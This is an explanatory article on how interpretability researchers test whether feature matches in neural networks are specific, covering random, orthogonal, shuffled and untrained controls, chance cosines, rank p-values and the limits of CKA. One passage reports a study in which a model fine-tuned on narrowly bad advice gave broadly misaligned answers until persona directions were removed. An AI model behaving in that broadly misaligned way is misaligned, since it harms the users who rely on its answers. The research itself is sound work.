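# Specificity controls for feature matches: null, random, orthogonal and nearby directions from the same layers

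## What a feature match claims and what a control rules out

A feature match is a claim that a feature inside a neural network corresponds to something else, either a feature in another network, layer or training run, or a concept with an ordinary name, such as refusal or the city of Paris. Researchers support these claims with scores that measure how closely two features agree, or how the network's output changes when they edit it along a feature. A high score doesn't show that the match is specific, because other features, or directions picked at random, might have scored just as well. A match is specific when the matched feature produces the result and plausible substitutes do not. Researchers test this by repeating the measurement or edit with the substitutes, and these comparison runs are the controls.

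### Activations, directions and edits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a vector of numbers for every token, its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

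h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, so a vector added at layer 10 is still part of the stream at layer 15 unless a layer in between cancels it.

Most work on feature matches treats a feature as a unit vector v in this space and takes the dot product v·h as the feature's strength on a token. This assumes that directions represent concepts, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

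In a toy layer with only two numbers per token, a feature v = (0.6, 0.8) has strength 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 on a token with activations h = (2, 1). To ablate the feature, a researcher subtracts 2v from h, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), a vector with zero strength along v. To steer with the feature, the researcher adds a multiple of v to h. Adding 3v gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the strength to 5. The length of the added vector, here 3, is called the dose. Real models have far more dimensions, such as the 5,120 in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model.

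One simple way to find a direction for a concept is to average the activations on sentences that contain the concept and subtract the average on sentences that do not. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the coefficients z at zero on any given token. A feature's vector d is its decoder direction. Ablating an SAE feature usually means subtracting its term, z times d. This differs slightly from the toy ablation above because the result may still have a component along d. An SAE dictionary normally has more directions than the space has dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal, and other active features may contribute along d.

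### Two claims that both go by "correspondence"

Some matches pair a feature with another feature. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) define an exact match between two SAEs trained from different random seeds. Their dictionaries are equivalent if reordering and rescaling the directions in one gives the other. To measure how closely two dictionaries match, they pair the features one to one to maximise agreement, then average the absolute cosine over pairs (1 for directions along the same line, 0 for directions at right angles). They reach about 0.80 on language-model activations with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients. Across layers, according to *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), researchers also match decoder directions, or they train one tied dictionary and skip the matching.

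Two features can point the same way and still do different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, works this out for SAEs on vision models. Remove a feature, separately remove its match, and compare what each removal took out of the layer. The squared difference, relative to the size of the first removal, is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between their coefficients across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Identical features give zero. With perfectly aligned directions that are never active on the same tokens (c = 1, r = 1, ρ = 0), the error is 2, which is worse than removing nothing at all (r = 0, error 1). Even a respectable-looking pair with both cosines at 0.9 and equal strengths comes out at 0.38, above Li's tolerance of 0.25.

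A stronger claim is that two matched features also have the same effect. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained one dictionary across four language models, injected the same feature into each and compared the tokens it made more likely. A feature for geological strata promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma-3 and Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

The other kind of match links a direction to a concept, usually within one network. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) builds a Paris direction from sentences about Paris, adds it to the residual stream on neutral prompts, and tests whether Paris words gain probability relative to Tokyo words. The paper accepts the causal claim only if the Tokyo direction reverses the effect and random directions do not produce it.

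Much of the evidence from steering and ablation is of this kind, and it applies only partly to matches between features. Suppose one direction in model A and one in model B each raise the rate of refusals, while random directions in either model do not. Each direction has passed a test of its effect on refusals, but the two may not be counterparts, since model A may have several directions that raise refusals. Barez and colleagues likewise say that a direction that steers refusal need not be its only representation, or a complete one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) includes the same reservation about steering directions that beat every control in the study.

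Finding the same feature repeatedly is also weak evidence. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for SAE features involved in translation in two Gemma models. In each model, 22 features recurred across four discovery settings, but only one improved translations across the large majority of 23 language configurations.

### The logic of a control

Suppose a researcher ablates a direction and the matching behaviour disappears. The direction may carry the concept, but there are other possible causes. Any edit of that size might have the same effect, the model might use the direction for so many things that removing it damages everything, or the fitting procedure might produce an effective direction from any set of labels. A control keeps one of these other causes in place and removes the claimed correspondence. If the behaviour still disappears, that cause is enough to produce the effect,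 and if it doesn't, that cause alone does not explain the original result.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, turns this into a rule. Match the nuisance factors as closely as the construction allows, remove the identity of the thing under test, and measure whatever the construction failed to match. The result to read is the excess:

specificity = effect of the tested edit − effect of the control edit

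Eftekharizadeh's experiments show how much a result can depend on which nuisance factor the control preserves. He gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence naming a wrong option as an expert's view, then tested whether the model's later explanation of its answer drew on that cue. In the strongest case, a fitted direction recovered the cue with an R² of 0.95, and editing along it changed the explanation more than editing along a random direction with the same covariance as the activations. But when he refitted the direction with the cue labels scrambled, it reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named.

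Passing a control is necessary for the claim but does not prove it. If an edit fails a control, the claim is not established for that edit at that place, though a different direction or layer might still carry the concept.

Two controls on the same score can rule out different explanations for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes (small classifiers that take activations as input) to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps position informative but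 breaks the link between each state and its label. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version.

### Four kinds of control

| Control | How to build it | Rival explanation it removes | Rival explanation left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | Take the correspondence away: no edit, a zero vector, shuffled pairs or labels, an untrained counterpart | The procedure or the scoring metric gives a high score by itself | Depends on the null; with no edit or a zero vector, any edit at all might do the same |
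| Random | Draw a direction without regard to the feature, usually from an isotropic Gaussian (every direction equally likely), and scale it to the same dose | Any perturbation of that size has the effect | Any direction that the network uses has the effect |
| Orthogonal | Take a substitute u, subtract its component along the feature, u − (u·v)v, and rescale | The substitute works only through leftover overlap with the feature | Other active or related directions have the effect |
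| Nearby same-span | Pick a learned or data-derived direction from the same layers, similar in activity, geometry or meaning, that is not the claimed counterpart | Any active or related direction in those layers has the effect | Several directions share the role, or the control differs from the feature in some unmatched way |

These four names are not standard. Papers also describe controls as layer-matched, activity-matched, covariance-matched or label-shuffled, and one control can fit two of the four categories, so a description of how the researchers built it is more informative than its label. Li, for instance, permutes the matches among trained features. This is a null because it destroys the pairing, but the substitutes are also learned features from the same layer.

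Null controls reveal faults in the score itself. Centred kernel alignment, a common similarity measure, compares two sets of activations and ignores any particular map between them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that randomly rotating a fitted map between two models ruined its predictions but left the similarity score unchanged.

The difficulty with random controls is defining "the same dose". The usual choice is a vector of equal length. *How Far Can You Steer?* also matched random directions by how much they disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts. This standard is more demanding because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very differently.

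A random direction may be one the network hardly uses, even if it is well scaled. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed a small set of "persona" directions while training a model on narrowly bad advice, and broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%, which rules out the idea that removing any few directions would have worked. But a random k-dimensional subspace captures only about k/d of the squared length of the activations, where d is their dimension, and the persona directions captured much more. Nadaf acknowledges that the comparison therefore can't distinguish an effect specific to these directions from an effect of removing directions the model measurably uses, and that a usage-matched control, which the study lacks, could.

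Making a random control direction orthogonal to the feature changes little, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is already nearly orthogonal to it. The step matters more when the control is a related direction. Researchers can also remove the overlap from the tested feature instead. Nadaf's persona directions overlapped with the model's default Assistant direction, at a cosine of 0.565, so he subtracted that component before removing them, and misalignment still stayed at 0.0%. An orthogonal direction can also affect behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single orthogonal random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one dose.

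Nearby controls address the rival explanation that Nadaf's random subspace does not rule out. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used substitute SAE features that were active as often and as strongly as the tested features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared each tested feature with five magnitude-matched controls from the same SAE, measured at the same positions.

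A control can also keep the direction and change the outcome being measured. *Criterion I3 — Specificity*, a page from an online guide to validity in this field, describes the "hub", a component whose removal hurts almost every task because so many computations pass through it. To check for this, the page recommends running the same ablation at the same strength on an unrelated task. None of the four substitutes in the table tests quite the same thing.

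All of these comparisons depend on a test that can detect an effect when one exists. A positive control checks this on a case where the effect is known to be present. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses directions built from the gradient of a word's score, which should influence the prediction of that word. In two of the four model-and-layer settings, the ablation test often gave the wrong result for these directions, so failing the test in those settings is weak evidence against a feature.

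### Isolated positives

A site is a place where researchers test a match, such as a layer, or a layer and a token position. Many claims cover a layer span, which here means a run of consecutive layers, not the linear-algebra span of a set of vectors. An isolated positive is a site that passes a test when neighbouring sites fail it, or when the same site fails with other seeds or stricter controls.

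Because the residual stream carries its contents forward, a real match at layer 12 will often leave some trace at layer 13, so a match that passes at only one layer needs explaining. It can be genuine, if a later layer cancels the feature or stops using it. It can also come from trying every layer and reporting the one that worked, which Eftekharizadeh calls a search with the control applied only at the end. He chose the layer by how well the fitted direction recovered the cue, and fixed that choice before looking at the effect of any edit.

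### Earlier forms of the idea

These controls are older than SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested maps that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They recomputed the maps after replacing the trained weights with random ones, and again for networks trained on shuffled labels. With random weights, maps from a method called Guided BackProp barely changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training; plain gradient maps did change. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes that predict parts of speech. Their control task gave each word a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, so the linear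 probe's result was much better evidence about the representation. Both designs drew objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, and in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) Guided BackProp passes after the researchers redesign the image task. Researchers have since applied the randomisation test to SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with key parts frozen at random values earned interpretability scores comparable to those of fully trained ones.

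## How random and orthogonal directions behave in many dimensions

Random directions are the easiest substitutes for a feature to generate. Geometry alone determines how similar they are to the feature, and in a model with thousands of dimensions they are nearly orthogonal to it. Beating one random direction is therefore weak evidence that a match is specific to the feature. This assessment changes when researchers search through many candidates or draw their directions from the activations instead of from noise.

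### The cosine of two random directions

Let the unit vector v be the feature, and draw a unit vector r with every direction equally likely. This is usually done by drawing d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and dividing the resulting vector by its length. The cosine between the two vectors is r·v, which averages zero because r and −r are equally likely.

To find its spread, turn the coordinate axes until v lies along the first one. The cosine is now just the first coordinate of r. The d squared coordinates of r add up to 1 and none of them is special, so each averages 1/d. This gives

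standard deviation of the cosine = 1/√d

The standard deviation of the cosine between a random direction and v is 1/√d. In the two-dimensional toy layer of the previous section it is 0.71, and half of all random directions have an absolute cosine of at least 0.71 with v. At d = 5,120 it is 0.014. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) used Gaussian controls in a model with 2,560 dimensions and reported cosines of 0 ± 0.02 with the tested directions, which matches 1/√2,560 ≈ 0.02.

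Two random directions in many dimensions very rarely have a large cosine. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove that the distribution of angles between random directions approaches a normal curve as the dimension d grows. At d = 5,120, a cosine of 0.1 is about seven standard deviations from zero, and a cosine at least that far from zero occurs roughly once in a trillion draws. A random control therefore compares the feature only with directions nearly orthogonal to it. It can't distinguish the feature from a direction at a cosine of, say, 0.3 to it, because no realistic number of draws will produce one.

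### A match is the best of many candidates

Researchers usually compare a feature with many candidates. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) matches each feature in one SAE to the most similar direction in the other. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) also starts from each feature's best match, and its main threshold is a cosine of 0.7. In both cases the score is a maximum over the N directions in a dictionary, and the maximum of many chance cosines is larger than a typical chance cosine.

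The tail of the normal curve shows how much larger. One random cosine exceeds t with a probability of roughly exp(−dt²/2). Among N candidates, about N × exp(−dt²/2) of them exceed t, and this number falls to one at

largest chance cosine ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

With N = 16,384 directions in d = 4,096 dimensions, ln N is 9.70 and the formula gives √(19.4 / 4,096) ≈ 0.07. This is slightly high, and the typical maximum is nearer 0.06. A single chance cosine in the same space has a standard deviation of only 0.016. Cai and colleagues prove that for the closest pair among n random vectors, d times the squared cosine grows like 4 ln n. This agrees with the formula, since there are about n²/2 pairs and 4 ln n is roughly 2 ln N when N counts pairs. The closest pair across two random dictionaries of 16,384 directions each would have a cosine of only about 0.10.

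A threshold of 0.7 is ten times the chance value, so chance matches are not a concern here, though they can be in fewer dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a synthetic experiment with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, and scores each feature's recovery by its highest cosine with any of the SAE's 3,200 directions. The formula gives 0.40 for a dictionary of random directions (the exact value is nearer 0.35, since the approximation is rougher in 100 dimensions). An average recovery score of 0.4 would therefore be very weak evidence that the SAE had recovered the features. The paper's finding avoids this problem because it counts cosines above 0.8, which one common type of SAE reached for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

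A control must go through the same search as the match, so a score that is the best of 16,384 candidates should be compared with the best of 16,384 substitutes. In the vision study, Li looked for a one-to-one match for each of 640 sampled features in SAEs trained from other seeds. Li then ran the same matching on five SAEs whose decoder directions stayed frozen at their random starting values, which gave 3,200 control pairs in each setting. Other control SAEs were trained on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the layer's activations. This kept the training procedure and the overall shape of the data but removed the rest of its structure.

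The choice of matching rule may matter less than whether one is applied to the control at all. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared its pick-the-best rule with one-to-one matching and found that the two rules matched nearly the same features, with an overlap of 0.978 (1 means identical sets).

When an experiment searches over dosages or weights, its control needs the same search. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, studied the average change in a model's activations when the prompt explains a task. They split this task vector into two components tied to the answer labels, plus a remainder, and tuned the weights of the two components over 42 trial evaluations. As a control, they split the same vector along two random directions and tuned those weights over 42 evaluations as well. The tuned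 random versions also sometimes beat the original task vector. Without this control, the researchers would have credited the label components with gains that tuning alone can produce. The label components still did clearly better than the random ones for task vectors built from instructions, and by a smaller margin for those built from worked examples.

### Subtracting the overlap

The orthogonal control removes a direction's component along the feature:

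r⊥ = r − (r·v)v, for unit v

Subtracting (r·v)v from r leaves a vector whose dot product with v is (r·v) − (r·v)(v·v), which is zero because v has unit length. In the toy layer with v = (0.6, 0.8), if r = (1, 0), then r·v is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6v leaves (0.64, −0.48), and rescaling to unit length gives (0.8, −0.6).

The subtraction removes a fraction (r·v)² of r's squared length, which was 36% in this example. For a random r, this fraction averages 1/d, or about 0.02% in 5,120 dimensions, and the vectors before and after the subtraction have a cosine of about 0.9999. An "orthogonal random direction" is therefore almost the same control as a "random direction", and reporting both adds little to reporting one.

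This makes one of Horiba and colleagues' results puzzling. Their second random control used only directions orthogonal to their two label components. For task vectors built from worked examples, the unrestricted random directions produced larger gains than the restricted ones, and Horiba and colleagues suggest that overlap with the label components may explain part of the gain. But in Llama 3.1 8B, one of their models, which has 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 2/4,096 of its squared length inside a two-dimensional subspace. With five draws per control, chance seems a more likely explanation. Overlap is still possible, because their search rescales only the part of the task vector that lies along each random direction, and that part is also tiny.

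The subtraction matters much more when the starting direction comes from data. Nadaf measured a cosine of 0.565 between the persona and Assistant directions. A substitute with that much overlap with the feature loses 32% of its squared length, and one at a cosine of 0.9 loses 81%. In the second case, rescaling stretches what remains by a factor of 2.3, so a small and possibly noisy part of the substitute becomes the whole control. If such a control has no effect, that may be because little of the substitute was left.

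### Random subspaces

Some features occupy several directions, and the natural random control for them is a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, k. By the earlier symmetry argument, each of d perpendicular axes captures 1/d of an activation vector's squared length on average, so a random k-dimensional subspace captures k/d of it on average. If the activations vary equally in all directions, every k-dimensional subspace captures exactly k/d of the variance. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a learned subspace can capture much more than k/d, as Nadaf's persona directions did.

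*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how much this control depends on k. Jiang trained small sequence models to track a running state, such as how deeply a string of brackets nests. At one layer, Jiang fitted a probe, removed its direction, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this many times. Jiang then deleted all the collected directions while the model ran to measure how much the task depended on them. In a transformer with 128 dimensions, deleting 32 probe directions removed 83% of the bracket accuracy above chance, while deleting 32 random directions removed 4%. With 100 directions, the figures were 93% and 59%. The second comparison is far less convincing because 100 random directions take up 78% of the space, and deleting them is enough to badly damage the model.

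However, the share k/d doesn't predict the damage. Deleting random subspaces of nearly the same size from the same kind of transformer reduced performance by only 0.1% on another task, tracking whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. In a pretrained model with 768 dimensions, deleting 256 random directions reduced performance by 42% on brackets and 2% on the odd-or-even task. The damage from a random subspace therefore has to be measured for each task, so Jiang compares the models at a shared k of 32, where most of the random controls still cause only mild damage.

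Matching k also leaves variance unmatched. Most of the probe directions in Jiang's study carried tens of times as much variance as a random direction. Jiang therefore added control directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Removing one of these controls reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4% in any of 32 settings, so variance alone did not explain the damage in settings where removing the probe direction harmed the model.

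### Draws that follow the shape of the activations

Instead of hoping that a random direction lands where the model is active, researchers can draw one that is likely to. A principal-component draw starts with the k perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, the columns of a matrix U, and mixes them with Gaussian weights a:

r = Ua / |Ua|

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) drew random directions from the span of the top eight components. If the tested feature lies entirely in that span, its cosine with such a direction has a standard deviation of 1/√8 = 0.35, compared with 0.014 for an isotropic draw in 5,120 dimensions. The measured value was 0.34. If only part of the feature lies in the span, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the length of that part.

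A covariance-matched draw uses all the dimensions but favours those with more variance. The researcher estimates the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, draws a vector from a Gaussian distribution with that covariance, and rescales it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* initialised one version of its random dictionaries this way, with Σ estimated from 100,000 tokens. For these draws,

standard deviation of the cosine with v ≈ √(variance along v / total variance)

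When the variance is equal in every direction, the ratio is 1/d and the formula reduces to the isotropic one. A feature that carries 4% of the variance typically has a cosine of 0.2 by chance.

The highest cosine expected by chance among N candidates also rises. Two covariance-matched draws are about as similar as two isotropic draws in a smaller space of dimension (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components and Σ denotes a sum. If that effective dimension is 100, the highest of 16,384 chance cosines is about 0.4, compared with 0.07 in the isotropic case. Learned dictionaries tend to concentrate where the activations vary, so the isotropic figure is best treated as a lower bound on the highest cosine expected by chance.

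Two methods meant to match the same covariance can also produce different controls. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested whether how readily a model accepts a false statement in its prompt depends on directions that encode how authoritative the statement sounds ("The grass is definitely purple" against "There is an unverified rumor"). They built one control by subtracting one real activation from another. They built the other by applying singular value decomposition to a matrix of activations and mixing the resulting main axes with Gaussian weights scaled by the singular values. They then projected the authority direction out of each control and rescaled the result. With these controls, the projection could remove a substantial overlap.

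In a Llama model, the effect of the authority directions was 2.9 times that of the strongest control of the first type, but only 1.2 times that of the strongest control of the second type, so the label "covariance-matched" doesn't fully describe a control. One possible reason for the difference is that subtracting two activations cancels whatever they share, including the average activation, while a decomposition of activations that still contain their average will often place that average among its top components.

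### The rank p-value

Once the controls exist, the simplest test is to rank the feature among them. Draw R control directions, count the number b that do at least as well as the feature, and compute

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

If the feature were just another draw from the control distribution, it would be equally likely to take any of the R + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(R + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give.

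| Control draws (R) | Smallest possible p | Draws that may tie or beat the feature at p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | impossible |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.010 | up to 4 |
| 250 | 0.004 | up to 11 |

The plain fraction of controls that did as well, b/R, is not a valid p-value, as *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows. With 20 draws and a 5% threshold, it produces a false positive 2/21 of the time, or 9.5%. It can also equal zero, and no correction for multiple tests can change that. In the paper's genetics example, with 30,000 inactive genes and 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes get p = 0 by chance. An SAE with 16,384 features and 1,000 control draws per feature would produce about 16 such zeros. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which (b + 1)/(R + 1) is exact, and explains that adding the ones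 amounts to including the original, unpermuted result among the permuted ones. The conditions exclude repeated permutations, which can be a concern with shuffled labels, but draws from a continuous Gaussian never repeat in practice.

Some published studies have too few draws for a strict test. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five Gaussian directions, so its smallest possible rank p-value is 0.167. Its main result barely depended on which of the five served as the control, with the standardised effect in the original answer format ranging from 4.84 to 5.06. This is much stronger evidence than the p-value alone, but it depends on other random directions behaving like these five, and five draws provide little information about rare exceptions.

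Comparing a feature with several types of control further increases the number of draws needed. Luo and colleagues wanted significance at 0.01 after correcting for three types. Their initial 100 draws per type were too few, because the smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or 0.030. They needed at least 299 draws per type and used 320.

With isotropic draws, a small p-value also rejects only the idea that the feature is a typical random direction, which hardly anyone believes about a direction fitted to data. How informative the test is depends largely on how the researchers built the controls. Shih and colleagues fitted extra directions to their authority data and compared them with 99 versions fitted to shuffled labels. With one extra direction, all 99 shuffled versions did at least as well as the real one, so p = 100/100 = 1. With three extra directions, 66 did, so p = 0.67. These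 added directions changed the model's answers on new examples, and an isotropic control might well have made them look specific.

### Why one direction is still one draw

R counts directions, and repeated measurements of the same direction don't increase it. Suppose a study draws R random directions and measures each in S separate runs. The variance of the average control effect is

(variance between directions) / R + (variance between runs) / (R × S)

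Adding runs shrinks only the second term, so with R = 1 the variance between directions stays at its full size.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* reused a single orthogonal random direction across 100 text-generation seeds. At the highest strength, it shifted the measured behaviour by −7.8 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to −2.7). The interval excludes zero, so this direction does affect the output, but according to the paper, one direction cannot characterise the effects of arbitrary ones. With only one random direction for comparison, the rank p-value of a tested direction can be no lower than 1/2.

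Using several training seeds doesn't solve the problem either. Ten fine-tuning runs from the same base model mostly share an activation space, so testing one random vector in all of them measures the same direction ten times. Networks trained from separate random starts don't share coordinates, so a fixed vector may relate differently to the features in each. But this still gives only one random direction per network, which mixes differences between directions with differences between networks. Researchers need several directions within each network to separate the two.

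## Similarity scores compared with shuffled, rotated and untrained counterparts

Many feature matches are based on scores that researchers calculate from stored activations and SAE weights, without editing either model. Almost any learned feature beats a random direction on these scores, so a more informative null starts from the real data and destroys one property of it, such as the pairing between two models' activations on the same text. The right property to destroy depends on the score, because every score is unaffected by some changes to the data.

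### What each score uses

Decoder cosine compares the directions of features in two SAEs. It needs no text, but it makes sense only if both sets of directions use the same coordinates. Activation correlation measures how the strengths of two features correlate across tokens when both models run on the same text. It doesn't use the features' directions, so the models can have different widths. With either score, every feature in one SAE is scored against every feature in the other, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. When the two sets are the same size, the algorithm gives every feature a partner, including features that have no real counterpart.

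Other scores compare whole layers. A researcher can fit a linear map W that predicts model B's activations from model A's, and report R² on new text. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no map. If X and Y hold the two models' centred activations, with one row per token, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

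where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Early work on whether models share features relied on scores like these, with mixed results. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired SAE features by activation correlation and reported similar feature spaces in different models. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only about 30% of the features in one large SAE reappeared in another trained on the same model with a different seed.

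| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairing | Each model's activations, or each SAE's features | Which token or feature in one model goes with which in the other |
| Circular time shift | Each feature's pattern over time, and the correlations among features within a model | The timing between the two models |
| Random rotation of a fitted map | Both sets of activations, and the size of the map's predictions | Which direction the map sends to which |
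| Covariance-matched noise | The mean and the variance along every direction | All other structure, and any link to the text |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the input tokens | Everything the network learned |
| SAE with a frozen random part | The data, the sparsity and the training of the other parts | The learned directions, or the learned conditions for becoming active |

### Why CKA can't check a map

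*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, a study from October 2026, tested several of these nulls in the same way as a genuine match. It used four pairs of layers from Pythia, a family of small open language models. The two layers in each pair came from models of different sizes. The researchers fitted W on half of 240 text passages and scored it on the other half. A correspondence passed their descriptive test if either R² or CKA exceeded 0.5. They also ran an intervention test, and its results are in the last column below. The scores are medians over the four pairs.

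| Candidate | R² | CKA | Accepted by the descriptive test | Agreement of transferred effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| Map fitted to shuffled pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Genuine map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | −0.01 |
| Map fitted to covariance-matched noise | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Map fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.01 |
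| Map to an untrained network | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |

The descriptive test accepted 12 of the 20 nulls. The rotated map's predictions kept their size but pointed in unrelated directions, so the squared error was about twice what predicting the average would give, and R² fell to nearly −1. CKA didn't change because its formula doesn't include the map W. Rotating the activations wouldn't change CKA either, because if Q is a rotation and XQ replaces X, then ‖YᵀXQ‖ equals ‖YᵀX‖, and the denominator also stays the same.

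Suppose both models have one feature for dogs and another, at right angles to it, for cats. One map pairs dogs with dogs and cats with cats, and another swaps them. CKA gives the same score whichever map the researcher proposes, so it can support the claim that two layers arrange the same texts in similar ways, but not a claim about which feature goes with which.

For the shuffled row of the table, the researchers shuffled the pairs only when they fitted the map. CKA still compared the two models on correctly aligned tokens, so this row doesn't test whether CKA responds to mismatched text. If they had shuffled the rows of X inside the CKA calculation, YᵀX would have shrunk and the score would have dropped.

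R², by contrast, did poorly at separating trained from untrained networks when the researchers repeated the experiment on ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences. The genuine map had a median R² of 0.47, and a map to an untrained network had 0.39. An untrained network still receives the same sequence, and its activations probably keep enough information about the input for a linear map to predict them. CKA separated the two cases much better, at 0.65 and 0.21. Since R² was the better score for detecting the rotated map and CKA for detecting the untrained network, a test that accepts a match when either score is high could wrongly accept both.

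More data fixes only some of these problems. When the researchers computed R² on the same Pythia examples they had used for fitting, 80% of the nulls passed with eight examples and 20% passed with 8,192. CKA does not depend on the map, and adding more text does not change that.

The intervention test accepted all four genuine maps and none of the nulls. The researchers took the difference between two activations of model A at one token position and added it to A. They passed the same difference through the map W, added the result to model B, and correlated the changes in the two models' predictions over 480 such edits per pair of layers. The genuine maps had a median correlation of 0.80, and every null was within about 0.01 of zero. An earlier version of the test overwrote every position with an averaged activation, which pushed both models towards the same common words. It gave a random-token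 control a score of 0.70 and the genuine pair only 0.39.

The figure of 12 out of 20 also depends on which nulls the researchers chose. They judged their first three nulls too weak because these had an acceptance rate of zero, and replaced them with harder ones. The result about rotation follows from algebra, so it holds for any choice of nulls.

### Matching decoders on SAEs that don't transfer

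McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared models that share an architecture and training data but start from different random seeds. One set was 104,000-parameter toy transformers that track nested brackets, and the other was nine Pythia-70m models. McCann trained an SAE on each model and matched the decoder directions. At the intermediate layers of Pythia, at least 99% of features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. The largest cosine expected by chance for 4,096 features in 512 dimensions is about 0.18, using the formula from the previous section. By this score, the models had learned nearly the same dictionary.

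McCann then ran one model's SAE on another model's activations, and it reconstructed them poorly. The average explained variance (R² for an SAE's reconstruction) ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across sites in Pythia and was negative at every site from the third block onward. To correct this, McCann used the standard orthogonal Procrustes method to fit a single rotation R that brings the second model's activations as close as possible to the first model's on the same text. After this rotation, the first model's SAE explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance. McCann concludes that the models learn the same features in differently rotated coordinates.

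The recovery looks less impressive beside a control in the same paper. When McCann gave the toy model's SAEs Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, they explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the noise's variance. McCann uses this baseline to show how badly the unrotated transfer fails. But the noise contains no features beyond its covariance, so an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding any. The rotated activations in the toy model scored only a little higher, at 0.976 to 0.990. Much of the recovery could therefore come from rotating one model's high-variance directions onto the other's. A rotation that aligns only these directions, without using information about which tokens go together, would be a useful further null, but McCann doesn't report one.

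The activity of individual features is better evidence, because noise would be active on the right tokens only by luck. McCann fed both models' activations to the same SAE and correlated each feature's activation strengths between the two models across tokens. In Pythia, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. After the rotation, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the site. So the rotation recovers a real correspondence, but a far less complete one than a reconstruction score of 0.99 suggests.

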